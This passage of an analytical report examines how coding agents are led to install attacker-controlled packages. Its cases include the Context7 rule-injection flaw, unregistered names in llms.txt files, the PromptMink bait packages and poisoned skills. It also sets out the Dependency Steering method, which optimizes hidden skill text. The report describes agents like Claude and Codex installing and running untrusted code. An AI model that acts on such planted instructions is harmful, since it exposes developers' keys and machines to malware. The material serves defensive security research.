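According to BeyondMachines, Noma reported the flaw to Upstash on February 18, 2026, and Upstash released a fix on February 23 that filtered the rules and added other safeguards. On August 18, the security company VulnCheck published a record of the flaw in CVE, the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) describes the affected software as Context7 "through 2.1.2". VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* credits the discovery to Eli Ainhorn of Noma, so the record concerns the same flaw that Upstash addressed in February.

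The record lists version 2.1.2 as affected, but according to Snyk's *@upstash/context7-mcp*, Upstash published that version on February 23, the day of the fix, and version 2.1.3 on March 4. If version 2.1.2 included the fix, the record shouldn't list it as affected.

Upstash most likely made the fix on its own servers. The numbered package is only the connector that passes requests from the agent to the service, and the API backend is private and separate from the published code, according to Context7's README. A filter on the backend would protect users whichever version of the connector they had. It would also protect people who connect to Upstash's hosted MCP server, an option in Context7's installation guide that requires no local copy of the package. In that case, "through 2.1.2" probably reflects the version that was current when the flaw became public, rather than the last unsafe one.

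Alternatively, the fix may have depended on a connector change that arrived only in version 2.1.3, which would have left users of 2.1.2 exposed for another nine days, but the record offers little evidence for this. VulnCheck names no fixed version, and Lutra Security's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* (2026) shows that the record treats unlisted versions as "affected" by default, so the record doesn't list 2.1.3 as safe either. HOL, which makes security software for coding agents, still found no fixed version in the record on November 17. Updating the connector, as BeyondMachines advises, is sensible either way, but a developer can't tell from its version number whether the service filters the rules.

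VulnCheck rated the flaw 6.4 out of 10, or medium, although Infosecurity Magazine had called it critical. NVD lists the ratings behind the score, which are no harm to Context7 itself and high harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of other systems, meaning the developers' machines. An attack requires only ordinary access to the service and a developer who uses it normally. HOL's page of November 17 did not mark the flaw as exploited.

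### Whether the same rules could promote a package

After the fix, Context7 kept custom rules, with the same limits on number and length that its documentation gave in December 2025. A sentence saying that a library needs a certain companion package would fit within the 255-character limit. Noma didn't test such a rule, but Shmueli's results suggest that some agents would follow it, since his guides also presented the planted package as a routine requirement.

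Such a rule would be as hard to filter as a false requirement in a manual, because recommending software is a normal use of the rules. One example in Context7's configuration guide is a rule to use Upstash Redis, one of the company's products, as a database. A false recommendation for a planted package could be worded the same way except for the name.

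## Documentation that names packages nobody had registered

When a company's genuine documentation names a package that nobody has registered, an attacker can publish a package under that name and wait for people and agents to follow the company's instructions. The attacker doesn't have to write false guides, as Shmueli did, or malicious rules, as Noma's researchers did. The page is not a poisoned document, because no attacker wrote or altered it, but an assistant that follows it still installs the attacker's package.

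In effect, the company has completed the planting step by accident, but the attacker cannot choose the name and has to look for others' mistakes. A program can do most of the searching by collecting documentation, extracting the package names and checking which ones exist in the registries.

These mistakes also undermine one of the better checks against poisoned pages, asking whether the library's real publisher knows of the package, because here the publisher's own site recommends it. In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) describes a study of the problem by Alon Hertz and colleagues at an Israeli startup. In remarks that a reader quotes below the post, Hertz distinguishes the problem from prompt injection, because a company can write a harmless instruction that becomes dangerous only when an outsider registers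 the package it names.

### How the names get there

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, copying mistakes, renamed or abandoned packages, and invented documentation as causes. Suppose a company announces a tool as examplepay-cli but publishes it as examplepay-tools. Anyone can then register examplepay-cli, and a single page that still uses that name is enough to send readers to the wrong package. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* also cites placeholder names that writers mean to replace but never do. In a large company, the person who writes the instructions may not be the one who publishes the package.

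Tom's Hardware cites an analysis of 13 million packages in which roughly 30 to 60 percent, depending on the programming ecosystem, lost development activity within two years of release. An inactive package still occupies its name on the registry, and an attacker can claim that name only if the owner deletes the package and the registry allows someone else to reuse it. Far fewer names are therefore available to attackers than there are abandoned packages.

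Language models also introduce errors when companies use them to write documentation. A model might invent a particular package name in only a small share of its answers, but once a company publishes one of those answers, every assistant that retrieves the page receives the name, including assistants whose models would never have invented it.

On npm, a company can limit the damage by publishing under its own scope. Clerk, which sells sign-in software, tells developers to install @clerk/eslint-plugin. If Clerk had forgotten to publish it, the install command would fail, but an outsider couldn't claim the name without control of the @clerk scope.

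Documentation can also link to an expired domain. This is sometimes worse than naming a missing package, because installation instructions often tell the user to download a script from a web address and run it immediately. Whoever registers the domain then supplies the script, and no package registry can scan it first. If the old link led only to further documentation, the new owner can put a poisoned document there, and the real company's site will still link to it. Language models invent domains as well as package names. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls registering these invented domains "phantom squatting".

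### huggingface-cli and react-codeshift

The best-known early case of an invented name in a company's instructions comes from Lanyado's research. Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models, offered a command-line tool that users ran by typing huggingface-cli. The tool came with the huggingface_hub package, and PyPI had no package named huggingface-cli. Language models nevertheless generated instructions to install one. Lanyado published an empty package under that name in late 2023 and reported in 2024 that it had received more than 30,000 downloads in about three months.

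He also found that the README, or introductory page, of an Alibaba research project told users to install huggingface-cli with pip. It is unclear whether the writer got the name from a language model. The command was called huggingface-cli, so a person could easily have assumed that the package had the same name, much as developers who import Beautiful Soup as bs4 try to install bs4.

A download count is a poor measure of how many people a package reached, because registry mirrors and security scanners also download new packages. Lanyado uploaded a second package with a meaningless name to estimate that background traffic. The comparison supports his conclusion that many downloads of huggingface-cli came from people who wanted it, but it can't show whether they had followed a model's advice, read Alibaba's page or guessed the name.

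In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido reported that an unregistered package name, react-codeshift, had spread to 237 repositories through skill files, which contain instructions for agents. The name blends jscodeshift and react-codemod, two real tools that rewrite JavaScript code. Eriksen registered it before an attacker could. It appears to have spread without malicious intent, unlike the package names in skills written by attackers.

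The skills told agents to run the tool with npx, a command included with npm that can download a package and run its program in one step. npm's new default of blocking install scripts would give little protection here, because npx runs the package's program itself. A person who reads a wrong name in a README still has to type the command, whereas an agent that loads a skill may run the command during an ordinary task. The error is also hard to correct once people have copied the skill, because a fix in the original repository doesn't reach their copies.

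### The scan of llms.txt files

Many websites now publish instructions for language models in a file called llms.txt. Jeremy Howard (2024) proposed the file in *The /llms.txt file, v2* to help agents use a site. The basic version contains a title, a short summary and a list of important pages with a note on each. A companion file, llms-full.txt, usually contains the documentation itself. On a software company's site, either file may include installation commands.

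Hertz and his colleagues at the startup Pandex scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. They found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files, since many sites had both. According to Schneier's post, 120 of the files, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Tom's Hardware reports 8,565 files, but that is probably a mistake, since Schneier, TechRadar and Mugglehead's *Faulty website documentation could trick artificial intelligence agents into installing malware* all give 8,265.

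Tom's Hardware also reports 237 faulty references, which is the same as Eriksen's count of repositories by coincidence. The packages belonged to six registries, including PyPI, npm and RubyGems. The domains included expired registrations and abandoned addresses on hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify. Some of the references were to packages that had moved or to outdated information, so not all of them may have involved a package or domain that an attacker could claim.

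The 120 sites make up 1.9 percent of the 6,214 domains, but they may be a larger share of the sites that publish these files, because some domains may have had neither kind. If each site had at most one file of each kind, the 8,265 files came from at least 4,133 sites, and the 120 would be at most 2.9 percent of the publishing sites. Both percentages include sites whose only fault was an unregistered domain, so neither is the share of sites that named an unregistered package.

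The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published packages that contacted their server when run. Tom's Hardware reports that the first contact came after four minutes. According to Schneier's post, a machine at a Fortune 500 company made contact within an hour, and a few dozen more contacts followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. Tom's Hardware also reports that the researchers found one reference that somebody had already exploited with real malware, and that they notified the software's publisher.

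One of the affected companies was apparently Clerk. The write-up calls its case "the cleanest proof" of the problem, in a passage also quoted by a reader of Schneier's post, because the command was in the company's own file and only the package was missing. Such errors can be hard to spot in a file as long as Clerk's. Fern's *Clerk — Agent Score* (2026), an automated check from April by a company that sells documentation software, counted 297,392 characters and 2,459 links in the file. All ten links that Fern sampled worked, but a working link doesn't show that a package named on the page exists. Fern also warned that most agents would cut off a file of that length, so an agent might never reach a faulty command near the end.

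### How the researchers identified the agents

When one program starts another, the operating system records the first as the parent of the second. A program can trace this chain by looking up its parent, then its parent's parent, and so on. If a developer installs a package by hand, the chain usually runs from a terminal window to a command shell, then to npm or pip, and then to the package's code. If a coding agent installs the package, the agent's process appears in the chain above the installer.

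The researchers' packages recorded this chain for each installation and sent it back to them. The records showed that the installing programs included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research had not responded to requests for comment when the report Schneier quotes appeared.

The process chain is much stronger evidence than a download count, which shows that someone fetched a package but not whether a person or an agent gave the command. However, a process name identifies only the program. Some coding agents can work with models from several companies, so the name doesn't always show which model chose the package. The chain also doesn't show whether the developer approved the command first.

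npm v12 blocks unapproved install scripts, so a contact from an npm package must have come from an older version of npm, an approved script, or a program that used the package after installation. The published accounts don't separate these cases.

### A test from request to running code

The researchers also ran their own test, asking each agent to use all of a vendor's documentation and to build and run a Node.js project with the vendor's software. The request didn't mention llms.txt or link to it. According to Tom's Hardware, two OpenAI models, GPT-5 Luna and Sol, ran the researchers' code at least 90 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 at medium effort ran it 30 percent of the time.

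These rates count only runs in which the agent found the instruction, followed it, and installed and ran the package. ImportSnare measured only as far as the import line, and Shmueli's test only as far as the project's files. But the request made success more likely by asking for all of the documentation and for a running program. Tom's Hardware doesn't give the number of runs, so the figures can't support fine comparisons between models.

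Tom's Hardware concludes that frontier models are more likely than their predecessors to run the package because they are more autonomous. Three models are too few to establish that, and Opus 4.8, at the low end of the range, is not an older model. The gap could just as well come from differences in how the companies train their models or in the software that runs them.

The 30 percent for Opus is notable because its more cautious behavior had protected it in other tests. Opus never put Shmueli's planted packages into the requirements file or the code, and Opus 4.8 avoided every package name with a wrong separator in the tests by Bagmar and Saraf. In those tests it could compare the suggestion with information it already had about Stripe or the correct name. When a vendor's genuine site names the vendor's own package, the model may have nothing to compare it with.

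### What the contacts prove

Hertz's study comes closer to measuring installation in real networks than any of the experiments with poisoned documents. Its process records show that coding agents inside companies installed packages that strangers had published under names from vendors' documentation.

The few dozen contacts don't show how often agents install a package named in faulty instructions, because nobody knows how many agents read those instructions. Forty installs would be a rate of 10 percent if 400 agents had read them, but only 0.1 percent if 40,000 had.

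Some of the contacts may also have come from machines that install packages to inspect them. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes an incident in which one of Anthropic's models published a package on PyPI during an evaluation and 15 systems retrieved it. At one affected organization, a security company, an automated malware scanner installed the package and ran its code as part of its normal work. A scanner would explain a first contact after only four minutes at least as well as an agent that happened to need the package then.

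The process chain helps rule out ordinary scanners, which would not have Claude or Codex as a parent process. It can't rule out a security team using a coding agent to examine suspicious packages, or a developer running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit the harm it can do. In both cases the agent installed the package, but an attacker might have gained little. The published accounts give only the total number of contacts, but the number with a coding agent in the chain would be more informative.

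It is also uncertain whether each agent got the name from an llms.txt file. The same command may have appeared on the vendor's ordinary web pages, in a tutorial or in the model's training data, or a model could have invented the name. Researchers could estimate the documentation's effect by registering similar names that no documentation mentions and comparing the contacts, as Lanyado did with his meaningless name, but none of the accounts describes such a comparison. The danger to the companies is much the same whichever copy of the instruction the agent read.

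Schneier expects attackers to exploit the problem and compares it to SolarWinds, the 2020 attack in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network-management software. The comparison fits the potential harm to a single company better than the number of companies affected. The SolarWinds update went to thousands of customers, while an attacker who registers one of these names reaches only the companies whose agents come across it. To reach a similar number, an attacker would have to claim many such names or find one in very popular documentation.

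### How often agents read llms.txt

Surveys disagree about how many websites publish llms.txt. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, summarizes several of them, the largest being Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read*, and adds its own count in *What is actually inside llms.txt*. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) covers hosting companies, and hrbrmstr's *What 100 Cybersecurity Vendors Tell AI Agents* (2026) covers the security industry.

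| Survey | What it covered | Share with an llms.txt file |
|---|---|---|
| Sistrix, cited by Common Crawl | All websites | Under 0.005% |
| Common Crawl | 6.56 million web addresses | 8.9% |
| webhosting.today | 736 hosting and infrastructure companies | 14.9% |
| Ahrefs | 137,210 domains | 28% |
| hrbrmstr | 100 cybersecurity companies | 34% |

The Sistrix figure of less than 0.005 percent can't describe the web today, because Common Crawl found 584,107 files, and there would have to be more than 11 billion websites for that share to be right. The other figures differ partly because each survey covered a different kind of site. At least about two thirds of the domains in Hertz's sample must have had a file, a much higher share than in any of these surveys. Either large technology companies and contractors publish the files unusually often, or the researchers started from domains they already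 knew had one. If they started from such domains, the 1.9 percent would apply to sites with the file, not to large companies in general.

Most of the files seem to go unread. Ahrefs found from server logs and live traffic that 97 percent were never read. Since 28 percent of 137,210 domains published one, only about 1,150 files had any reader. Semrush, another search-data company, monitored one site's logs for two months and saw no visits to the file from four well-known AI crawlers, including OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

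But these crawlers gather pages in bulk for AI companies, whereas a coding agent fetches documentation when a developer gives it a task, so a lack of crawler visits is weak evidence about how often agents read the files. Ahrefs' sample also covers websites of all kinds, including many, such as restaurant sites, that few developers would ask a coding agent to read. According to the specification's website, as quoted by a reader of Schneier's post, the files are used most in software documentation, where agents follow them to find reference pages and tutorials. The files that agents do read may therefore be the ones most likely to contain installation commands.

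Evidence from software companies is thin. Backpack for Laravel's *llms.txt and MCP didn't move the needle for us. Here's what did* reports that adding an llms.txt file did little to help agents use Backpack, a tool for building administration pages. That is one company's experience, and a file that doesn't improve an agent's code could still give the agent a wrong package name.

Few companies seem to monitor llms.txt for changes. webhosting.today found no control that would detect an altered file on any of the 110 hosting companies' domains, although an outside audit can't see internal monitoring. Detecting changes would also not catch the errors that Hertz found, because a package or domain can become available while the file that names it stays the same. Catching those errors requires looking up the names again periodically.

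Server logs don't record every time an agent reads a company's documentation. Pkg Stats' *llmstxt-cli* describes a program that copies llms.txt files from a collection of more than 650 entries into a developer's project, stores them as skills for Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and more than 30 other agents, and adds a section to CLAUDE.md that refers to them. An agent can then read the local copy without contacting the company's website. If the company later corrects a package name, the old name stays in the local copy until someone updates it.

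## PromptMink: package documentation written to persuade coding assistants

In the PromptMink campaign, attackers published packages with their own documentation, so they didn't have to look for mistakes in a company's documentation. A project built with the help of a coding agent came to depend on one of these packages.

ReversingLabs, which sells malware-detection tools, reported the campaign on April 29, 2026. In *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, Pezo (2026) counts 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months, beginning in September 2025. He attributes them to Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that The Hacker News (2026) also links to the Contagious Interview campaign and a fraudulent IT worker scheme.

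The clues include the hosting service the attackers used, the web addresses that received stolen data, and a focus on cryptocurrency. Other criminals could share any one of these, so the overlap with earlier North Korean campaigns is stronger evidence. The security company Panther attributes one of those campaigns, Contagious Trader, to the same group with high confidence. But Panther cites ReversingLabs among its sources, so the two companies' attributions aren't fully independent.

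### Bait packages and payload packages

The attackers published two kinds of package, bait and payload. A bait package offers working functions for cryptocurrency developers and contains no malicious code. It lists many dependencies. Most are popular and harmless, but a few are payload packages, which contain the malware. Anyone who installs the bait gets the payload too, because npm installs a package's dependencies automatically.

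The best-documented bait is @solana-launchpad/sdk. It has functions for creating and trading tokens on pump.fun, a service for launching cryptocurrencies on the Solana blockchain. Its first two versions didn't include the malicious dependency, @hash-validator/v2, which the attackers added in version 1.0.2. The attackers disguised this dependency as a small utility, but it stole files.

ReversingLabs began detecting @hash-validator/v2 on September 25, 2025, and npm removed it on October 7. That day, the attackers republished the same code as @validate-sdk/v2, with the same version number. They then released a new version of the bait package that depended on @validate-sdk/v2. Snyk's *@solana-launchpad/sdk* dates bait releases to October 7 and 8. On November 20, when the security company JFrog reported on part of the campaign, the attackers changed another bait package's dependency in the same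 way.

The bait package kept its name, registry page and history each time, so the attackers lost only the payload, which they could easily replace. A project that already used the bait could receive the new payload through a routine update. The project's list of direct dependencies would show only the bait, so a reviewer would have to check its indirect dependencies to find the malware.

### From readable scripts to compiled code

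The malware itself changed as scanners caught it. Pezo gives these dates for the main stages:

| Start | Form of the malware | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Obfuscated JavaScript on npm | Collected .env and .json files, which often contain keys and settings |
| February 23, 2026 | Python package on PyPI | Added an SSH key so that the attackers could log in remotely |
| February 28, 2026 | JavaScript bundled with Node.js in an executable file | Hid the script inside a binary |
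| March 17, 2026 | Compiled Rust code in npm packages | Copied entire projects and extended remote access to Windows |

Obfuscated code is code rewritten to make its purpose hard to understand. A language model probably helped obfuscate this package's code, since the README still contained the model's offer to obfuscate that file as well. A scanner could still examine the obfuscated JavaScript as text, but once the attackers had put it in an executable file, the scanner had to extract the script first.

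But the executable also contained a complete copy of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. This increased the payload from 5.1 kilobytes to about 85 megabytes, which was suspicious because developers who use npm packages outside a browser already have Node.js. Compiled Rust code avoided the extra size and left no readable script to extract. It also hid the code from coding agents, which can easily read text files but would need special tools to analyze a binary.

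CSO Online's *Supply-chain attacks take aim at your AI coding agents* (2026) describes an expansion across registries and languages "such as Python and Rust", but all the packages on Pezo's list were on npm or PyPI. Rust was used only to write some of the malware inside the npm packages.

The functions in @validate-sdk/v2 appeared to encode and validate data but stole files when other programs called them, so npm's later block on install scripts would not reliably have stopped the theft.

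### The README as a retrieval source

A package's registry page displays a README that the publisher wrote. When a coding agent searches a registry for a library and opens that page, it retrieves the README like any other documentation. According to CSO Online, many agents already search npm and PyPI for components on their own.

Unlike in the Context Hub and ImportSnare cases, the attacker therefore doesn't need to get a document into someone else's collection. Publishing a package on a public registry also publishes its README, so planting the document is almost certain to succeed. The harder step is retrieval, because the agent has to find this package among millions of others.

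Other websites spread the bait package's documentation by copying it. Socket, a security company, reproduced the full README on its page *@solana-launchpad/sdk*, and UNPKG's page of the same name displayed an earlier version. An agent searching the web could find the installation command on such a page without visiting npm.

Asking the library's real publisher about the package also helps less here than it would with a false Stripe guide, because the bait package was described as an "independent" module for pump.fun, with no claim to be official. Pump.fun's operators might never have heard of it, but that is also true of many legitimate packages that outsiders write for popular services.

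### LLM optimization abuse and knowledge injection

Pezo describes the campaign's method as a combination of "LLM Optimization (LLMO) abuse and knowledge injection". LLM optimization, by analogy with search-engine optimization, means shaping material so that language models are more likely to recommend something. In PromptMink, the attackers made the package look as suitable as possible for the project an agent was working on. By knowledge injection, Pezo means making the documentation believable, so that the model accepts its claims about the package.

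According to Pezo, the main difference from ordinary social engineering is that attackers can test the bait in advance. For example, an attacker could ask an assistant 100 times to build a token-trading program and count how often it chose the bait. If it chose the bait only 5 times, the attacker could rewrite the README and try again. Testing a deception on human developers is slower and might alert them. But Pezo presents no evidence that the PromptMink attackers ran such tests.

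He infers that the attackers wanted to reach agents from the number of packages and from the READMEs, which promoted how well the packages worked. He writes that these "suggest" agents "might have been" the real targets, but elsewhere in the report he says without qualification that the attackers engineered the documentation to appeal to agents.

The README of @solana-launchpad/sdk is much plainer than that description. The September 2025 text on UNPKG lists the package's functions and gives one usage example. The example imports a package with a different name, probably because the attackers copied the text from elsewhere. An agent that followed it exactly would have written a program that needed that other package.

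By March 2026 the attackers had corrected the import and added more functions and longer examples. The text on Socket describes the package as "comprehensive" but otherwise reads like ordinary reference documentation, and none of it is addressed to AI agents. Pkg Stats' *@solana-ipfs/sdk* shows that another bait package had the same introduction by January.

A detailed list of functions helps an agent see that a package can do a job, but it also helps human developers do so. The READMEs of other bait packages may have been more boastful, but this one's wording doesn't show whether the attackers wrote it for agents or people.

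A README could still plausibly influence an agent's choice. CSO Online quotes a warning from American and allied security agencies that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and ImportSnare showed that a recommendation in a manual can change which package a model imports. Neither concerns the PromptMink READMEs, so the only evidence on whether those READMEs worked comes from the two cases in which Pezo's team found someone using the bait.

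### The OpenPaw commit

OpenPaw is an autonomous agent that trades cryptocurrency and posts on social networks. Purple Squirrel Media built it for the Solana Graveyard Hackathon and published it on npm as openpaw-graveyard. On February 28, 2026, a commit that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added @solana-launchpad/sdk to the project's dependencies.

The README in Pkg Stats' *openpaw-graveyard* tells users to put their API keys in a .env file, including a key for Bankr, which OpenPaw uses to trade. The malware collected .env files, so it could have taken these keys. Pezo says the commit gave the attackers access to users' wallets and funds, but he doesn't report that anyone lost money.

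The co-author line is good evidence that Claude helped prepare the commit, but it doesn't show who chose the package. A developer could have found @solana-launchpad/sdk and told Claude to add it, or Claude could have searched npm, read the README and selected it. Both would leave the same co-author line.

Pezo does not publish the prompt, the session log, or a list of the pages Claude read, so readers cannot tell from public evidence whether the README caused the choice or whether a human named the package.

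It is unclear from the finished project why anyone wanted the package. According to Pkg Stats, version 3.0.0 of OpenPaw had 28 commands, none of which launched a token, and it exchanged tokens through Bankr. The bait package does not appear in OpenPaw's README. The developers may have planned a pump.fun feature and dropped it, or left it out of the documentation. Either way, the project provides little evidence that an agent chose the package because the package's README closely matched the task.

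### Zora's post on Moltbook

In the other case, a bot called Zora came closer to giving a reason. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched on January 28, 2026, according to IBM. Later that month, Zora announced there that it had created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency based on a joke or trend. In a comment about the hardest part of the work, Zora wrote that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed.

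That fits Pezo's account, since an agent looking for a particular function may well search READMEs. But Zora could also have learned about the function from the package's code, a search result or its owner. The comment describes the choice after the fact, and language models can give plausible explanations that don't match what they did.

It is also uncertain who was responsible for the post. Forrest and Caravello, in *Claws and Effect*, discuss whether activity on Moltbook is autonomous or directed by people. CSO Online raises the possibility that the attackers ran Zora themselves to advertise the package. Pezo says that the bot's human owner also commented on X, which makes this less likely. However, Panther reports that the people behind Contagious Trader used false developer identities and promoted their repositories through verified accounts on X, so the owner's comment doesn't rule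 it out.

### Other ways the package could have been chosen

OpenPaw's developers could have found the bait package through such promotion, without an agent's help. Contagious Trader's operators also used bots to add stars to their GitHub repositories. A developer who saw a recommendation on social media might have trusted the package and asked Claude to install it.

Moltbook is another possible route. OpenPaw was built to read and post there, and Zora had named the package in a comment about a month before the commit. OpenPaw's developers, or an agent working for them, could have seen that comment, though there is no evidence that they did. If they did, a stranger's recommendation would have mattered more than the README.

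The package's name alone might also have been enough. Someone looking for a software development kit to launch tokens on Solana could guess "solana-launchpad/sdk", and a language model could generate the same name. If Claude did so and then found that the package existed, the process would have resembled slopsquatting. The short description in npm's search results could also have been enough, before anyone opened the README.

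If Claude did search for a pump.fun library, it would have had alternatives. For example, a skill on Playbooks includes instructions for agents to install @pump-fun/pump-sdk. These alternatives suggest that something made Claude favor the bait package, but they don't show what it was.

A log of the session in which Claude prepared the commit would probably settle whether the README caused it to choose the bait. Researchers could at least test whether the README was capable of causing that choice by giving the same model the same task many times, with the detailed README in half the runs and only the package's name and one-line description in the other half. If the model chose the bait equally often in both halves, the README would have made little difference.

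Pezo also claims that the packages deceived coding agents more successfully than they deceived humans. Two cases are too few to support that comparison, and he gives no number for human developers. Agents' choices may also be easier to find, because a co-author line or a Moltbook post identifies an AI system, while a person who installs the bait package for a private trading program leaves no public trace.

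### Downloads, victims and later activity

Socket recorded 59 downloads of the bait in a week in early April 2026, down 54 percent from an implied total of about 127 in the earlier period. Some of these downloads may have come from registry mirrors and security scanners. Pezo doesn't give download totals or a number of victims, so the campaign's overall reach is unknown.

The attackers kept updating the bait after the OpenPaw commit. Version 1.0.13, which Snyk dates to March 18, added a dependency that contained the new Rust malware. If OpenPaw's developers updated the package after that, they would have received this malware too. Pezo saw no sign that the campaign was stopping when his report appeared at the end of April.

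Warnings about the package spread slowly. Spectra Assure Community's *@solana-launchpad/sdk*, a public page of ReversingLabs' scan results, shows that the company's automated system flagged the latest version in about March and a researcher did so about a month later. OSV's *MAL-2026-5495* (2026), an entry in a public database that security tools use, dates from June 10, more than three months after the OpenPaw commit. The entry advises anyone who installed the package to treat the computer as fully compromised and replace every key stored on it. It doesn't show whether the attackers were still active in June.

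## Skills and instruction files that steer package choice

In the PromptMink case, nobody could show that the agent had read the bait package's README. There is less doubt that a coding agent reads its standing instructions, because its software puts them in the model's input.

### Standing instructions and retrieved manuals

A skill keeps its instructions in a file called SKILL.md. According to ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy*, Anthropic developed the format and published it as an open standard in late 2025. An instruction file applies to a whole project or folder. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md for this, while Codex, Cursor and other agents use AGENTS.md. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that since September, Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md in folders that have no CLAUDE.md.

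A poisoned manual reaches the model only when a developer asks about its subject and it outranks other documents. An AGENTS.md file doesn't have to outrank anything. In VS Code, for example, the chat feature adds the file to every request, according to Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking*. Once the file is in the agent's working folder, it is almost certain to reach the model. A skill is slightly less likely to reach it, because somebody has to install the skill before the agent can load it for suitable tasks.

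Standing instructions also have more authority than documentation. An agent can weigh a manual against what it already knows, so it is being careful if it ignores an odd requirement in a Stripe guide. But its job is to obey the project's instructions, including its own company's rule about which library to use. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that agents treat AGENTS.md as trusted context by design.

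Documentation and agent instructions are hard to separate because both can contain the same material. Instruction files often include usage examples and lists of preferred packages, and a skill can come with reference documentation in the same folder. Text also moves between the two. One program described earlier saves companies' llms.txt files as skills, Shmueli's false Stripe guide got agents to copy a requirement into CLAUDE.md, and react-codeshift spread by accident through copied skills. Once text is in a skill or instruction file, an agent has a stronger reason to follow it, even if the wording hasn't changed.

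### What Dependency Steering optimizes

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Me, Import This*, studied how well a skill can promote a planted package. In the attack they call Dependency Steering, a malicious skill keeps its apparent purpose but makes an agent more likely to choose the attacker's package during harmless tasks. The attacker can publish the package and test drafts of the skill on the target model or a substitute, but can change only the skill's text, not the model or the developer's request.

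They measure success with this rate:

rate(S) = (1/|Q|) × Σ P(p ∈ Deps(M(S, q))), summed over every q in Q

Here S is the skill, p is the planted package, Q is the set of test tasks, |Q| is the number of tasks, and q is one task. M(S, q) is the model's answer to q when its input includes the skill, and Deps is the set of packages that the answer imports, installs or lists as dependencies. The main tests used one answer per task, so the rate is the share of answers that import, install or list p. ImportSnare counted only import lines, so its measure is slightly stricter.

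The method adds a passage to an ordinary skill and leaves the rest unchanged. A language model writes candidate passages, and another model scores them on three qualities:

score = (α × I + 10β × H + 10γ × F) / (α + β + γ)

The variable I measures how fully the answer uses the planted package, on a scale from 1 to 10. H measures how well the passage hides its purpose and F how naturally it reads, both from 0 to 1. The weights α, β and γ set how much each measure counts. An optional veto reduces the score to 1 if the passage openly names the package.

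Suppose one passage scores 9 for use of the package, 0.3 for hiding its intent and 0.8 for fluency, while another scores 6, 0.9 and 0.9. If the last two scores are multiplied by 10 and all three are averaged with equal weights and no veto, the first passage gets about 6.7 and the second gets 8, so the search selects the better-hidden passage. If only use of the package counts, the search selects the first.

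The main experiments used that second setting. Liu and colleagues set the weights for hiding and fluency to zero and turned off the veto to find the highest success rate the attack could reach. The published rates therefore don't show how well the attack works when the attacker also has to keep the passage inconspicuous. The researchers also didn't report showing the skills to human reviewers.

The search keeps a library of approaches that have worked and adapts them to new tasks. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, its success rate rose from 79 percent after one round to 90 percent after five and 93 percent after twenty.

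### How often the models named the package

Liu and colleagues tested five open models: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. They reused Spracklen and colleagues' Python prompts, which included model-written tasks and Stack Overflow questions. They kept the tasks related to requests, a popular library for fetching data over the web, and named the planted package awesome_request. They used 90 percent of these tasks for the search and the other 10 percent for testing.

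They also tried two simpler attacks. One plainly recommended the package in the skill. The other used a Bayesian search, which tries combinations of preset kinds of edits and uses the results to choose the next one. Each percentage in the table is a simple average over the four sets of prompts.

| Model | Any invented package, with an ordinary skill | Planted package, plain recommendation | Planted package, Bayesian search | Planted package, full method |
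|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 9 | 9 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 19 | 12 | 23 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) | 2 | 41 | 61 | 67 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (14 billion) | Under 1 | 39 | 44 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion) | 2 | 53 | 69 | 81 |

The figures for ordinary skills measure how often the models invented some other package. They don't include how often the models named awesome_request without the attack, but that rate was probably close to zero, since a model has little reason to come up with this exact name.

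A plain recommendation alone got the Qwen models to name the package in about 40 to 50 percent of answers. It had little effect on Llama, but the full method raised Llama's rate from 9 to 67 percent. The largest Qwen model was the easiest to steer, whereas the most capable Claude model was the most cautious in Shmueli's test. Greater ability can therefore make a model follow a bad instruction more reliably, unless the model has also learned to question such instructions.

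Averaged over the five models, the full method's success rate was 79 percent on each of the two sets of model-written tasks, but 41 and 54 percent on the two sets of Stack Overflow questions. The Stack Overflow questions probably better reflect what developers ask, although people using an agent may write requests more like the model-written tasks.

The paper claims that the full method beat both simpler attacks in every setting, but its results include exceptions. On recent Stack Overflow questions, the Bayesian search reached 32 percent on Phi-4-mini and the full method 22 percent. The tests also used few tasks. Judging by the percentages, there were probably around 30 generated tasks for the Qwen models and 70 to 77 for the other two. If the largest Qwen model's 100 percent on one set came from 32 tasks, the true rate could be as low as 89 percent.

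### Other names, libraries and models

The method also worked with suspicious package names. With a plain recommendation, the misspelling requets stayed below 15 percent on every model, probably because the models corrected it to requests. The full method raised its rate to between 61 and 100 percent. The meaningless string dhskhdjn reached between 26 and 100 percent. These results support the evidence from malware_seaborn and the "_hl" packages that the surrounding text matters more than a reassuring name.

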